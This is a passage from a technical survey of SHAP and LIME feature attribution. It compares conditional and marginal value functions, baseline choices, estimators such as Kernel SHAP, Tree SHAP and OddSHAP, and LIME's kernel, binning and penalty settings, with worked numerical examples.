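The dispute can be illustrated by extending the coin example to three models, one that returns the first feature, one that returns the second, and one that returns their average. Since the two features are always equal, all three models give the same output for every input that can occur. The conditional version gives all three attributions of 0.25 and 0.25. The marginal version gives 0.5 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 and 0.25 for the third. Conditional attributions depend only on the model's outputs for realistic inputs, whereas marginal attributions also depend on how the model arrives at them. A programmer looking for a bug needs to tell the three models apart, but a scientist who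 wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome may not need to.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend marginal values for explaining a model, as in their loan experiment, and conditional values for learning about the data, as in their gene experiment. They think most applications aim to explain the model. Gnasso (2026) takes a similar view. He calls the choice "not a settled matter" and says the two versions estimate different quantities, neither better in general. He prefers conditional values when the question is which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data.

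On this view, giving credit to unused features can be a fault or an advantage. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of their mortality model but included it when they computed conditional attributions. It received credit because it is correlated with features the model used, and those features became relatively less important. The attributions therefore depend on which unused features the analyst includes. With three identical coins instead of two, each would get one sixth.

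Chen and colleagues argue that conditional attributions could help detect bias. A lender may remove a sensitive feature such as ethnicity from its model, but the model may still rely on it indirectly through correlated features. A conditional attribution can reveal this, while a marginal one always gives the removed feature zero. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor who finds credit for a sensitive feature may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Both are right, because a conditional attribution alone can't distinguish direct use from correlation. An auditor can tell them apart by computing both conditional and marginal attributions, which is easy for linear models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computed both with SHAP's own software for linear models in a study of fairness on US census data.

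*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to the assumption that explaining the model should usually come first, because being "true to the model" takes the model out of the setting where people use it and so doesn't help in judging its effect on real populations. This is a fair criticism of Chen and colleagues' general recommendation, but less so of marginal values themselves, because a refused applicant still needs them to learn which entry on the form to change.

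Human analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* rated several variants. They found the clearest was the one that draws every absent feature independently, but that variant also produces the most unrealistic inputs. The ratings are therefore a reason to present marginal values simply, but not to trust them more.

Some alternatives use the direction of dependence between features, which often cannot be determined from a dataset alone. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which features cause which others to measure each feature's total effect on the prediction, then splits that effect into a direct part and a part that runs through other features. *RelShap* (2026) considers tables in which one column determines another, and lets credit move only from the derived feature to its source. If the second coin is a copy of the first and the model returns the second, this rule changes the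 marginal values from 0 and 0.5 to 0.25 and 0.25. If the model returns the first coin, the values stay at 0.5 for the first coin and 0 for the unused copy. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) reviews mathematical alternatives to the conditional average and notes that researchers have only recently begun to propose theoretical criteria for choosing a value function.

Researchers don't agree on which version is the norm. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* says the conditional version "has become standard", while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, from the same year, calls the interventional version common. Sarpong and Commey endorse the advice that any paper reporting Shapley attributions should name the version it used.

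### What the baseline data change

After choosing marginal values, an analyst still has to choose the baseline data, the rows that supply values for absent features. In the coin example, a single baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of 1 and 0. A baseline of (1, 1) is the same as the input, so both attributions are 0. The marginal values of 0.5 and 0 are the averages of these two results.

The choice of comparison population changes what SHAP values explain. Suppose a linear risk score adds 1 point for every ten years of age and 3 points for smoking, so a 70-year-old smoker scores 10. Compared with a general population where the average age is 40 and 20% of people smoke, SHAP assigns 3 points to age and 2.4 to smoking. Compared with patients at a heart clinic where the average age is 70 and 80% smoke, it assigns 0 to age and 0.6 to smoking. The general-population values explain why this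 patient scores higher than a typical member of the public, and the clinic values explain why the score is slightly above the clinic's average. A doctor who saw only the clinic values might think that the model ignores age.

Because of the baseline data, SHAP can also give different credit to features that the model treats identically. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the input. If the first feature is 2 in 90% of the baseline data and the second in only 10%, their SHAP values are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi say this violates symmetry, since the model treats the features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that the more unusual value should account for more of the difference from the average. Their reply is convincing if the user wants to know what sets this input apart from the rest of the data, but not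 if they want to know how the model weighs its inputs.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline when the context suggests one, as in their loan example. Features the model doesn't use then always get zero attribution, and the user knows exactly what the input is being compared with. When no single baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over a set of baselines, which makes the comparison less specific.

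Conditional values also depend on how the features relate to each other in the data. If the second coin were independent of the first in another population, the conditional values there would be 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.25 and 0.25, even though the model, the input and the average of each feature would be the same. A hospital that compares conditional attributions from two sites may therefore mistake a difference between the sites' patients for a difference in how the model works.

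## How SHAP values are computed in practice

A model with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions, and the Shapley formula uses an output for each one. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions and thirty give about 1.07 billion. At a tenth of a second per coalition, ten features take under two minutes and thirty take more than three years. The marginal value function averages each coalition's output over the baseline data, so with 100 baseline rows, even ten features require about 100,000 runs of the model.

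Practical algorithms therefore evaluate only some coalitions, or use the model's internal structure. Sampling error comes from using only some coalitions or baseline rows, and it shrinks with more model runs. Approximation error comes from a simplification in the algorithm itself, so more runs do not remove it.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling averages each feature's credit over a random selection of feature orders instead of all n! of them. One pass through an order gives every feature a credit and needs only n − 1 new coalition outputs, because the outputs with no features and with all features are the same for every order. The credits in each pass sum to the difference between those two outputs, so the estimates satisfy completeness even after a single pass, and a correct total does not show that the individual values are accurate.

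The estimates are right on average, and their typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the COVID-19 example, the fever's credit varies between 0.03 and 0.10 across the six orders, with a standard deviation of 0.029. The true value is 0.072. An average over 100 random orders has a standard error of about 0.003, and halving that error takes 400 orders.

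Running each feature order forwards and then backwards often makes the estimate more accurate. In Example A, adding u first gives 0 to u and 1 to s, and the reverse order gives 1 to u and 0 to s, so averaging the two passes produces the exact value of ½ for each feature. This average is exact for any value function without interactions among three or more features.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates all the values together by regression. It takes a set of coalitions with their outputs and finds the attributions that minimise

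Σ π(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ]²,

where the outer sum runs over the coalitions S and the inner one over the features in S. The weight π(S), called the Shapley kernel, is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. LIME's regression uses a different kernel.

With four features, a coalition of one gets a weight of 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4, a coalition of two gets 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8, and a coalition of three gets 3/(4 × 3 × 1) = 1/4. There are 14 such coalitions. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite, which means that the regression must match those two outputs exactly. Lundberg and Lee turn this into two constraints:

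φ₀ = v(∅) and φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅).

The second constraint is completeness, so Kernel SHAP's estimates have the right total however few coalitions it uses.

Example B is small enough to solve by hand. The only coalitions left are a alone and b alone, each with an output of 0 and a weight of ½. The constraints require φ₀ = 0 and φ_b = 4 − φ_a. The regression therefore minimises ½φ_a² + ½(4 − φ_a)², which is smallest at φ_a = 2. This gives φ_b = 2, so both values are the same as before.

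The regression gives the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if the value function is purely additive, the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients. Otherwise, the estimate varies from one sample to the next.

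Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, examined whether KernelSHAP's estimates are also biased, meaning wrong on average. They built a provably unbiased version and ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census income model. Almost all of the error in both was random variation, which was much smaller in the original. They recommend the original because its bias is negligible.

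They also proposed a stopping rule. The user estimates each SHAP value's standard deviation during the run and stops when the largest standard deviation is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest SHAP values. The user can also use these estimates to forecast how many more samples the run will need. The rule suits features at the top of a ranking better than those with values near zero, for which 1% of the gap may exceed the value.

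Kernel SHAP needs far fewer samples if it evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of features that the coalition leaves out. Across four datasets, Covert and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples without this pairing, or about nine times on average.

In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain that pairing works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs of complementary coalitions, not their sums. In the sickness task, fever alone and cough alone are complements, and both give a score of 5. If both gave 500 instead, each symptom would still have a SHAP value of 1. Paired sampling removes the irrelevant sums from the regression. It isn't guaranteed to help, because a paired sample covers fewer independent coalitions, but it helped on every dataset where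 Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with unpaired sampling.

### Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP computes exact SHAP values for decision trees and for models that add up the outputs of many trees. It needs access to the trees themselves, and it has two settings with different value functions.

The interventional setting uses the marginal value function. For each baseline row, it considers each leaf of a tree separately. The path from the root to a leaf consists of tests such as "age above 60". If only the input passes the tests on a feature, that feature must be present for the model to reach the leaf. If only the baseline row passes them, the feature must be absent. If both pass, the feature makes no difference, and if neither passes, no coalition reaches the leaf.

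A leaf therefore contributes its value only when a specific set of *a* features is present and another set of *b* features is absent. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) compares this to a logical AND. The resulting Shapley value is the leaf's value times (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)! for each feature that must be present, and minus the leaf's value times *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)! for each feature that must be absent.

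Suppose a leaf has the value 6, and the model reaches it only when age and blood pressure come from the input and smoking status comes from the baseline. Age and blood pressure each get 1 from this leaf, and smoking status gets −2. The algorithm adds up such contributions over all leaves and trees, then averages over the baseline rows, without having to list the coalitions.

The path-dependent setting needs no baseline data. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes it, the algorithm follows the input at every split on a present feature. At a split on an absent feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training data that went down each one. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives a method that runs in time proportional to TLD², for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, by tracking the proportion of coalitions that reaches each leaf. For 100 trees with 16 leaves and depth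 4, TLD² is 25,600, regardless of how many features the data have. Later algorithms are faster but compute the same values. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) describes one that uses polynomial arithmetic, and *QuadraSHAP* uses a form of numerical integration that is exact for this problem.

Interventional values show how the output changes when the input's values replace those of the chosen baseline rows. Path-dependent values show how the average output changes as the input's features become known, with averages weighted by the branch shares in the trained trees. In this respect they resemble conditional values, but *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that using the branch shares implicitly assumes that the features a tree splits on are independent of the rest. This is consistent with the simulation by Aas and colleagues in which an early version of Tree SHAP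 came no closer to the conditional values than Kernel SHAP did.

Path-dependent values can also differ between two models that give the same output for every input. Suppose two fair coins now agree in 90% of the training data, and the model returns the first coin. One tree splits only on the first coin. Another splits on the second coin and then, in both branches, on the first. When both coins are 1, the path-dependent values are 0.5 and 0 for the first tree but 0.3 and 0.2 for the second, and only the second pair matches the conditional values. The interventional values are 0.5 and 0 for both trees. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) makes the general point that interventional values depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, while path-dependent values depend on how training built the trees.

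Tree SHAP's values are exact only for the chosen setting. The path-dependent setting approximates conditional values, and more computation does not reduce the approximation error.

### Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP

Deep SHAP breaks a neural network into simple components. For each component, it calculates every input's SHAP value relative to a baseline and divides it by that input's change from the baseline, which gives a multiplier. It then multiplies these multipliers backwards through the network, as in the chain rule for derivatives, and multiplies the result by the difference between the network's input and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee adapted this backward pass from DeepLIFT.

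Deep SHAP is approximate because it combines the components as if each one were linear. Take the function max(0, x₁ + x₂) at the input (2, −1), with baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 with both features present, 2 with only x₁ and 0 with only x₂, so the exact SHAP values are 1.5 and −0.5. Deep SHAP instead compares the input with the baseline. The sum x₁ + x₂ rises from 0 to 1 and the output rises by the same amount, so every multiplier is 1 and the attributions are 2 and −1. Both pairs sum to 1, so checking completeness would not reveal the error.

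GradientSHAP computes feature attributions from slopes, as Cedro and Chlebus (2026) describe in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. The algorithm draws a random baseline, picks a random point between that baseline and the input, adds random noise, and computes the slope of the output with respect to each feature. It then multiplies each slope by the difference between the input and the baseline, and averages the results over many draws.

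More draws make the average more stable, but it approximates Shapley values only under assumptions that include independent features and a roughly linear model between baseline and input. Example B is far from linear, and without noise its GradientSHAP values converge to 4/3 for a and 8/3 for b, while the exact SHAP values are both 2.

### Pixels, words and groups

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 features, too many for most coalition methods. Users therefore group the pixels and treat each group as one feature that is either wholly present or absent. Cedro and Chlebus divide such images into 196 square patches for feature permutation, another attribution method. Fumagalli and colleagues use a grid of only 16 patches so that they can evaluate all 65,536 coalitions and compute the exact values.

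A group's SHAP value need not equal the sum of its members' values, because grouping changes the players in the game. Suppose a model outputs 6 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature gets 2, so the first two together get 4. If the first two form a group, the game has two players, both required for the output, so the group gets 3. Adding up SHAP values after the calculation, as Aas and colleagues suggest for related features, is therefore not equivalent to grouping the features beforehand. A patch with a value near zero may also contain pixels with strong but opposite effects.

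In text, the features can be words, sentences or tokens (the pieces of words that language models process). *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and treats question and image tokens as players in one game. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions over tokens, words and pixels are comparable only if a study states how it formed the groups.

Some researchers regard attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. Such a model produces a sequence rather than a single number, so the user must first choose an output to explain, such as the probability of one token or the correctness of an answer. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, which adds random variation to every coalition's output.

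### Estimators from 2017 to 2026

The first evidence for Kernel SHAP's efficiency was a small comparison in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size and tracked one feature's value. Kernel SHAP was more accurate than the older Shapley sampling method for the same number of model runs, particularly when it used a penalty that favours sparse solutions. But the older method sampled separately for each feature, so it made less use of each run than permutation sampling does.

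*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which samples every coalition size equally often for the regression, whereas Kernel SHAP favours very small and very large coalitions. Musco and Witter proved that the regression fit is close to the best possible one when the number of model runs is roughly proportional to n log n, where n is the number of features. The accuracy of the SHAP values also depends on how close the value function is to additive. On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the shap package's Kernel SHAP, which already used pairing.

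Newer estimators replace the linear regression with a more flexible model of the value function. RegressionMSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits decision trees to the sampled coalitions, computes the trees' exact Shapley values, and then uses the samples to estimate and correct the remaining error. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses trees to find the important interactions and then fits a regression to the part of the value function that affects Shapley values.

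Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators, using about 100 coalitions per feature. The table shows each estimator's mean squared error on four of the eight test cases and its average rank across all eight. Errors are comparable only within a column because the models' outputs have different scales.

| Estimator | Film-review sentiment (14 tokens) | Cancer (30 features) | Health survey (79 features) | Crime (101 features) | Average rank |
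|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions evaluated | 1,440 | 2,281 | 5,864 | 11,126 | |
| Permutation sampling | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 1.50 |

In the same comparison, the tree-based estimator without its correction step had an error of 5.3 on the crime data, about twice that of permutation sampling. Using more samples does not necessarily remove the bias from such an approximation. Another method assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. It did very well on most of the tree models but poorly on the language and image models, where such interactions matter.

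Most of the tabular tests use tree models, because Tree SHAP can compute the true values to compare estimates against. This may make estimators that use trees look more accurate than they would on other models. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computed exact values for neural networks and found that Leverage SHAP still beat Kernel SHAP, but that RegressionMSR's accuracy varied greatly between datasets.

The strongest results so far come from Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, published in November. Their estimator maintains a statistical model of the value function, including how uncertain each prediction is. It uses this model to choose the next pair of coalitions to evaluate, picking the pair that should be most informative about the Shapley values. Its average error over 14 test cases was the lowest at every budget from 256 to 8,192 coalitions, and it sometimes needed about half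 as many coalitions as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. It was not always best on small problems. On film reviews with 14 players, its average rank was 2.9 at the smallest budget and 1.7 at the largest.

Choosing coalitions also takes time. ShapleyOG's own calculations took about a minute for 2,048 coalitions, and around 15 minutes for 8,192 with many features. If each evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor for the same total time when each evaluation took 0.1 seconds or more.

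In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) extend these ideas to interactions between features. They tested a tree-based estimator on 54 datasets, including language and vision-language tasks, and used 2,048 model calls to explain a model that matches images to text. They found that the correction step reliably helps for single features but can increase the error for interactions among many features.

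Studies of large language models often have to use far fewer samples. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used Kernel SHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affect the answers of five models. It sampled 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions, or two per feature, compared with about 100 per feature in the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues. This took 57,000 calls per model in the main experiment and about 1.4 million calls in the whole study. The adjectives with the largest effects passed significance tests in all five models, but this doesn't show that the SHAP values for any one question are accurate.

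One way to reduce computation is to train a second network to predict the SHAP values directly. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* describes such a method, FastSHAP. After training, each explanation takes little computation, but any error the network has learned remains in its predictions.

### What a study must report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. Applied to SHAP, the items that another researcher would need to reproduce the numbers are:

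- the trained model, the input and the exact output explained, for example a probability or a score before its conversion to a probability;
- the features, any grouping, and any rescaling or smoothing before display;
- the baseline rows, or the rule for selecting them and their number;
- the value function, which for Tree SHAP includes the choice between the interventional and path-dependent settings;
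- the algorithm, the number of coalitions or orders, and the random seed;
- an estimate of the sampling error, such as the spread over repeated runs.

Researchers should also report the software version, because default settings have changed between releases. For images and text, they should specify what replaces an absent patch or token.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model that has 14 features. They use interventional Tree SHAP with 1,000 rows of training data as the baseline, and report that the computation is exact, with no sampling error. The values are exact for those 1,000 rows, but a different 1,000 would give somewhat different values. A study that selects its baseline rows at random should therefore publish the rows or the seed, even when the algorithm is exact.

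## How LIME differs from SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear formula to the model's outputs for varied inputs. They differ in which varied inputs they use, how they weight them, and whether the formula must exactly match the prediction being explained. LIME leaves most of these choices to the user, so "LIME" can refer to several calculations whose results mean different things. Sarpong and Commey treat the distribution of the varied inputs as LIME's defining choice, as the value function is for SHAP.

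### From samples to coefficients

Ribeiro and colleagues set out the method in five steps:

1. Describe the input by features a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the superpixels of an image (patches of similar neighbouring pixels).
2. Create samples by removing random subsets of these features, for example by deleting words or greying out superpixels.
3. Run the model on each sample and record its output.
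4. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original input.
5. Fit a linear surrogate that uses only a few features, and report its coefficients as the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [F(z*) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the samples, z describes a sample in the surrogate's terms, and z* is the same sample in the form the model accepts. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the sample and the input. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complicated surrogates.

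Ribeiro and colleagues use a penalty that forbids more than K features. Finding the best K features would take too long, so they select K with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those K by ordinary least squares.

The meaning of a coefficient depends on how z describes a sample. In the on-off version, z records which features are present, so a coefficient estimates the effect of including a feature. In the slope version, z holds the raw feature values, so a coefficient estimates how fast the output changes as the feature increases. By default, the standard software for tabular data instead divides each feature's range into bins and records whether the sample falls into the same bin as the input.

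### Example B with features switched on and off

In Example B, the output is 4 when a and b are both present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the kernel halves a sample's weight for each absent feature, and there is no penalty. The best-fitting surrogate then has an intercept of −16/9 and a coefficient of 8/3 for each feature.

| Features present | Model's output | Weight | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
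| neither | 0 | ¼ | −16/9 |
| a only | 0 | ½ | 8/9 |
| b only | 0 | ½ | 8/9 |
| both | 4 | 1 | 32/9 |

LIME's coefficients fail completeness here because they sum to 16/3 (about 5.33), while the difference between the full and empty coalitions' outputs is 4. The surrogate also gives 32/9 (about 3.56) for the prediction instead of 4. No linear model can fit all four outputs exactly, and LIME spreads the error over all of them. Kernel SHAP requires an exact fit for the empty and full coalitions, so all of its error falls on the two single-feature coalitions.

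The number 8/3 has a simple interpretation. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that weighting the samples with this kernel is equivalent to drawing them differently, with each feature present independently with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)).

Here e^(−1/σ²) is ½, so q is ⅔. Without a penalty, a feature's coefficient is the average effect of adding it when every other feature is present with probability q. Adding a raises the output by 4 if b is present and has no effect otherwise, so a's coefficient is ⅔ × 4 = 8/3.

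The kernel width therefore controls how much of the rest of the input is present when LIME measures a feature's effect. With a very wide kernel, q approaches ½ and all coalitions count equally. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that the coefficients are then Banzhaf values, a game-theoretic alternative to Shapley values that gives equal weight to all coalitions of the other players when averaging a player's effect. With a very narrow kernel, q approaches 1, and the coefficient approaches the effect of deleting the feature from the full input. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves the wide-kernel result for LIME and confirms the narrow-kernel one in experiments.

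LIME and SHAP can give very different attributions for a model that outputs 6 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. LIME gives each feature a coefficient of 6q², where q is the probability that a feature is present in the weighted samples. This coefficient rises from 1.5 with a very wide kernel to 6 with a very narrow one. The Shapley value of each feature is 2, the average of 6q² over all q from 0 to 1. The Shapley value equals the average of LIME's coefficient over q for every value function, so SHAP in effect averages over all levels of completeness, while LIME uses only one.

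### When LIME becomes Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values under specific settings. All of these conditions have to hold:

- the surrogate uses on-off features, without bins or raw values;
- the loss is the weighted squared error, with the Shapley kernel in place of LIME's exponential one;
- there is no penalty and no limit on the number of features.

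LIME's result matches a given set of SHAP values only if both calculations also fill in missing features the same way. LIME usually replaces a missing feature with a single value, such as grey for a superpixel, while Kernel SHAP normally averages over many rows of data.

Changing the width of LIME's own kernel is not generally enough to produce Shapley values. With two features, a very wide kernel gives the Shapley values. In Example B these are 2 and 2, although the surrogate's output for the full input is then 3 instead of 4. With three or more features, no width gives the Shapley values for every model. But if the value function has no interactions, any positive weights give the same coefficients, and unpenalised on-off LIME agrees with SHAP exactly.

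Lundberg and Lee write that LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The on-off version without a penalty can violate only local accuracy. It satisfies consistency because each coefficient is an average of a feature's effects, with nonnegative weights that are the same for every model, so the coefficient cannot fall when all of those effects rise or stay the same. Limiting the number of features removes this guarantee, because a feature whose effect has grown can still be dropped in favor of another.

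### Example A and the local slope

In Example A, the output is 2us − u, and the input is u = −1 and s = 0. The on-off version with the same weights as before gives each feature ⅔, because the coalition values are a quarter of those in Example B. SHAP gives each feature ½.

The slope version gives a different sign. Suppose the samples vary u and s independently, and the kernel's weight is a product of one factor for each feature, as it is for ordinary Euclidean distance. Let p be the weighted share of samples with s = 1. The output rises one for one with u in those samples and falls one for one in the rest, so without a penalty the coefficient of u is

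p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

If s is 0 or 1 equally often and the kernel weights samples with s = 1 a quarter as much as those with s = 0, p is 0.2 and the coefficient is −0.6. A narrower kernel moves the coefficient towards −1, the exact slope at the input, and a wider one moves it towards 0.

The slope of −0.6 and the SHAP value of +½ are both correct because they measure different things. The slope describes what happens if u increases a little while the switch mostly stays off, and the SHAP value describes how much u = −1 contributed compared with the average. Since u is below its average and the local slope is negative, the contribution should be positive. The SHAP formula for linear models multiplies the slope by the difference between u and its average, which here gives −0.6 × −1 = +0.6, the same sign as the SHAP value.

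A local slope is more useful than a SHAP value when someone can change a feature slightly and wants to know the effect on the output. A borrower who could pay off a little debt before applying needs the slope of the model's output with respect to debt, whereas a SHAP value compares their current debt with other people's. But a slope can miss a feature that mattered a great deal. If a model adds 10 points of risk to everyone with a blood pressure above 140, the slope for a patient at 170 is zero. This correctly shows that lowering the pressure to 165 wouldn't reduce the score, but it doesn't show that high blood pressure added 10 points.

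Estimating the model's slope at an input requires deliberately choosing a small neighbourhood. Tan and colleagues show that if LIME adds normally distributed noise to the raw features and uses no weighting or penalty, its regression becomes SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over noisy copies of the input. As the noise shrinks, the result approaches the exact slope at the input.

### How local the default settings are

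*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the most detailed theory of LIME on tables. It analyses the software almost exactly as people use it. By default, LIME divides each feature into four bins with equal shares of the training data and draws 5,000 samples. For each feature in a sample, it picks a bin at random and then a value within that bin. The kernel weights each sample according to how many of its features fall outside the input's bins, and the kernel's width grows with the square root of the number of features.

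With LIME's default kernel width, a sample that differs from the input in every bin still gets about half the weight of one that differs in none (e^(−2/3), or 0.51), so the explanation is much less local than the name suggests. In the limit of a very wide kernel, a feature's coefficient is the model's average output when the feature is in the input's bin minus its average output when the feature is in any other bin. Two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's outputs for them differ. Explanations can also differ greatly between two almost identical inputs on opposite sides of a bin boundary.

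Some results are favourable to LIME. Apart from noise, it gives a coefficient of zero to features the model doesn't use, and for a linear model each coefficient is proportional to the feature's weight in the model. But the factor depends on the bins LIME divides the feature into, and it can be zero.

For example, suppose a linear model gives a weight of 3 to a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the feature is 1 in the input. With four bins, the input's bin is centred on 2.5 and the centres of the other three average −0.83, so LIME's coefficient is 3 × 3.33 = 10. With five bins, the input's bin is centred on 0 and the centres of the other four also average 0, so the coefficient is 0. The marginal SHAP value is 3 × 1 = 3 regardless of the number of bins. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this cancellation in an experiment with ten features, where every coefficient fell close to zero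 when they went from four bins to five.

The kernel width can have a similar effect. The earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) weighted samples by their distance from the input instead of counting bins. The model it explained was 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignored the other eight features. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features have equally steep slopes. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. This cannot happen to a linear model with the default kernel, because the explanation's coefficients then don't depend on the width. For a non-linear model of wine data, however, changing the width of the default kernel reversed the sign of a coefficient.

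These problems are worst for someone who runs LIME once with one setting. Collecting more samples does not help, because the coefficients converge to values set by the chosen bins and width. Rerunning LIME with other reasonable settings would at least show which coefficients change sign.

Like marginal SHAP, LIME typically ignores dependence between features when it creates samples, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out. Tabular LIME samples each feature separately, so it also loses the dependence among absent features, which marginal SHAP keeps.

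### Choosing the segments of an image

For images, LIME uses segments instead of bins. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example where no choice of segments works. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", hiding patches cannot reveal that the tone of the whole image is responsible. More often, the problem is that the segments are the wrong size or shape.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned documents into types. Such networks often rely on identification codes printed on the page, a dataset flaw that other researchers had already documented. They divided 60 pages into segments in two ways. When each block of text was its own segment, LIME ranked the code first on 15 pages. With SLIC, a standard superpixel algorithm, the code was among the top five segments on only 5 of those 15. On the other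 10, its average rank was about 39, because the superpixels had merged it with the background. An auditor who saw only the SLIC explanations would probably have missed the network's reliance on the codes.

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses a large pretrained segmentation model to find whole objects and, if the user wants more detail, their parts. The paper acknowledges that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model being explained works. For example, if a network relies on the texture of a small patch of a dog, but the only available segment is the whole dog, the explanation might be misleadingly tidy.

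### The penalty

Limiting the number of features in a LIME explanation can hide a feature that matters as much as those shown. In Example B with a limit of one, LIME keeps either a or b, although they have equal effects. The one it keeps gets 8/3 and the other gets 0. If the samples are random, one run may report a and the next b.

Ridge regression, the software's default for tables when the user sets no such limit, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients instead. The penalty shrinks the coefficients less as the total weight of the samples grows. In Example B, with a penalty strength of 1 and one sample of each coalition, the coefficients fall from 2.667 to 0.889. With 5,000 samples spread evenly over the four coalitions, they fall only to 2.662. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the default penalty made practically no difference at the default width for tables.

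For images, the penalty can make a large difference because a narrow kernel gives the samples almost no weight. Tan and colleagues consider an image with 20 segments and a kernel width of 0.25, which they give as the default. A sample with half its segments hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and even a sample with one hidden segment has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷. The penalty then has more influence than the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero. This also explains why the coefficients in the wine experiment vanished at very narrow widths. Without a penalty, they would approach the effect of moving each feature out of its bin, and that effect is usually not zero.

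### Variation between runs

LIME's samples are random, so two runs with the same settings can give different explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. For linear models, their bound on the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, as does the error of permutation sampling for SHAP.

Narrow kernels make this much slower. In the example with 20 segments, only about 1 in 50,000 random samples hides at most one segment, so a run with 16,384 samples will probably contain none. When Tan and colleagues used that many samples to explain an image twice, the two explanations overlapped by less than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

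They propose drawing samples directly with the probability q instead of drawing them evenly and then weighting them. This converges to the same coefficients, and they prove that it needs far fewer samples when there is a penalty. At a width of 0.25, however, it hides any given segment only about once in nine million draws. Results at such a width may agree only because the samples hardly vary, and a user who wants the effect of hiding one segment could hide each one in turn. Knab and colleagues describe other variants that estimate how many samples are needed or add prior knowledge about the features.

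Recent measurements range from poor to very good agreement. Telnoff and colleagues compared the rankings from repeated runs by rank correlation, where 1 means identical order:

| Segments | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 |
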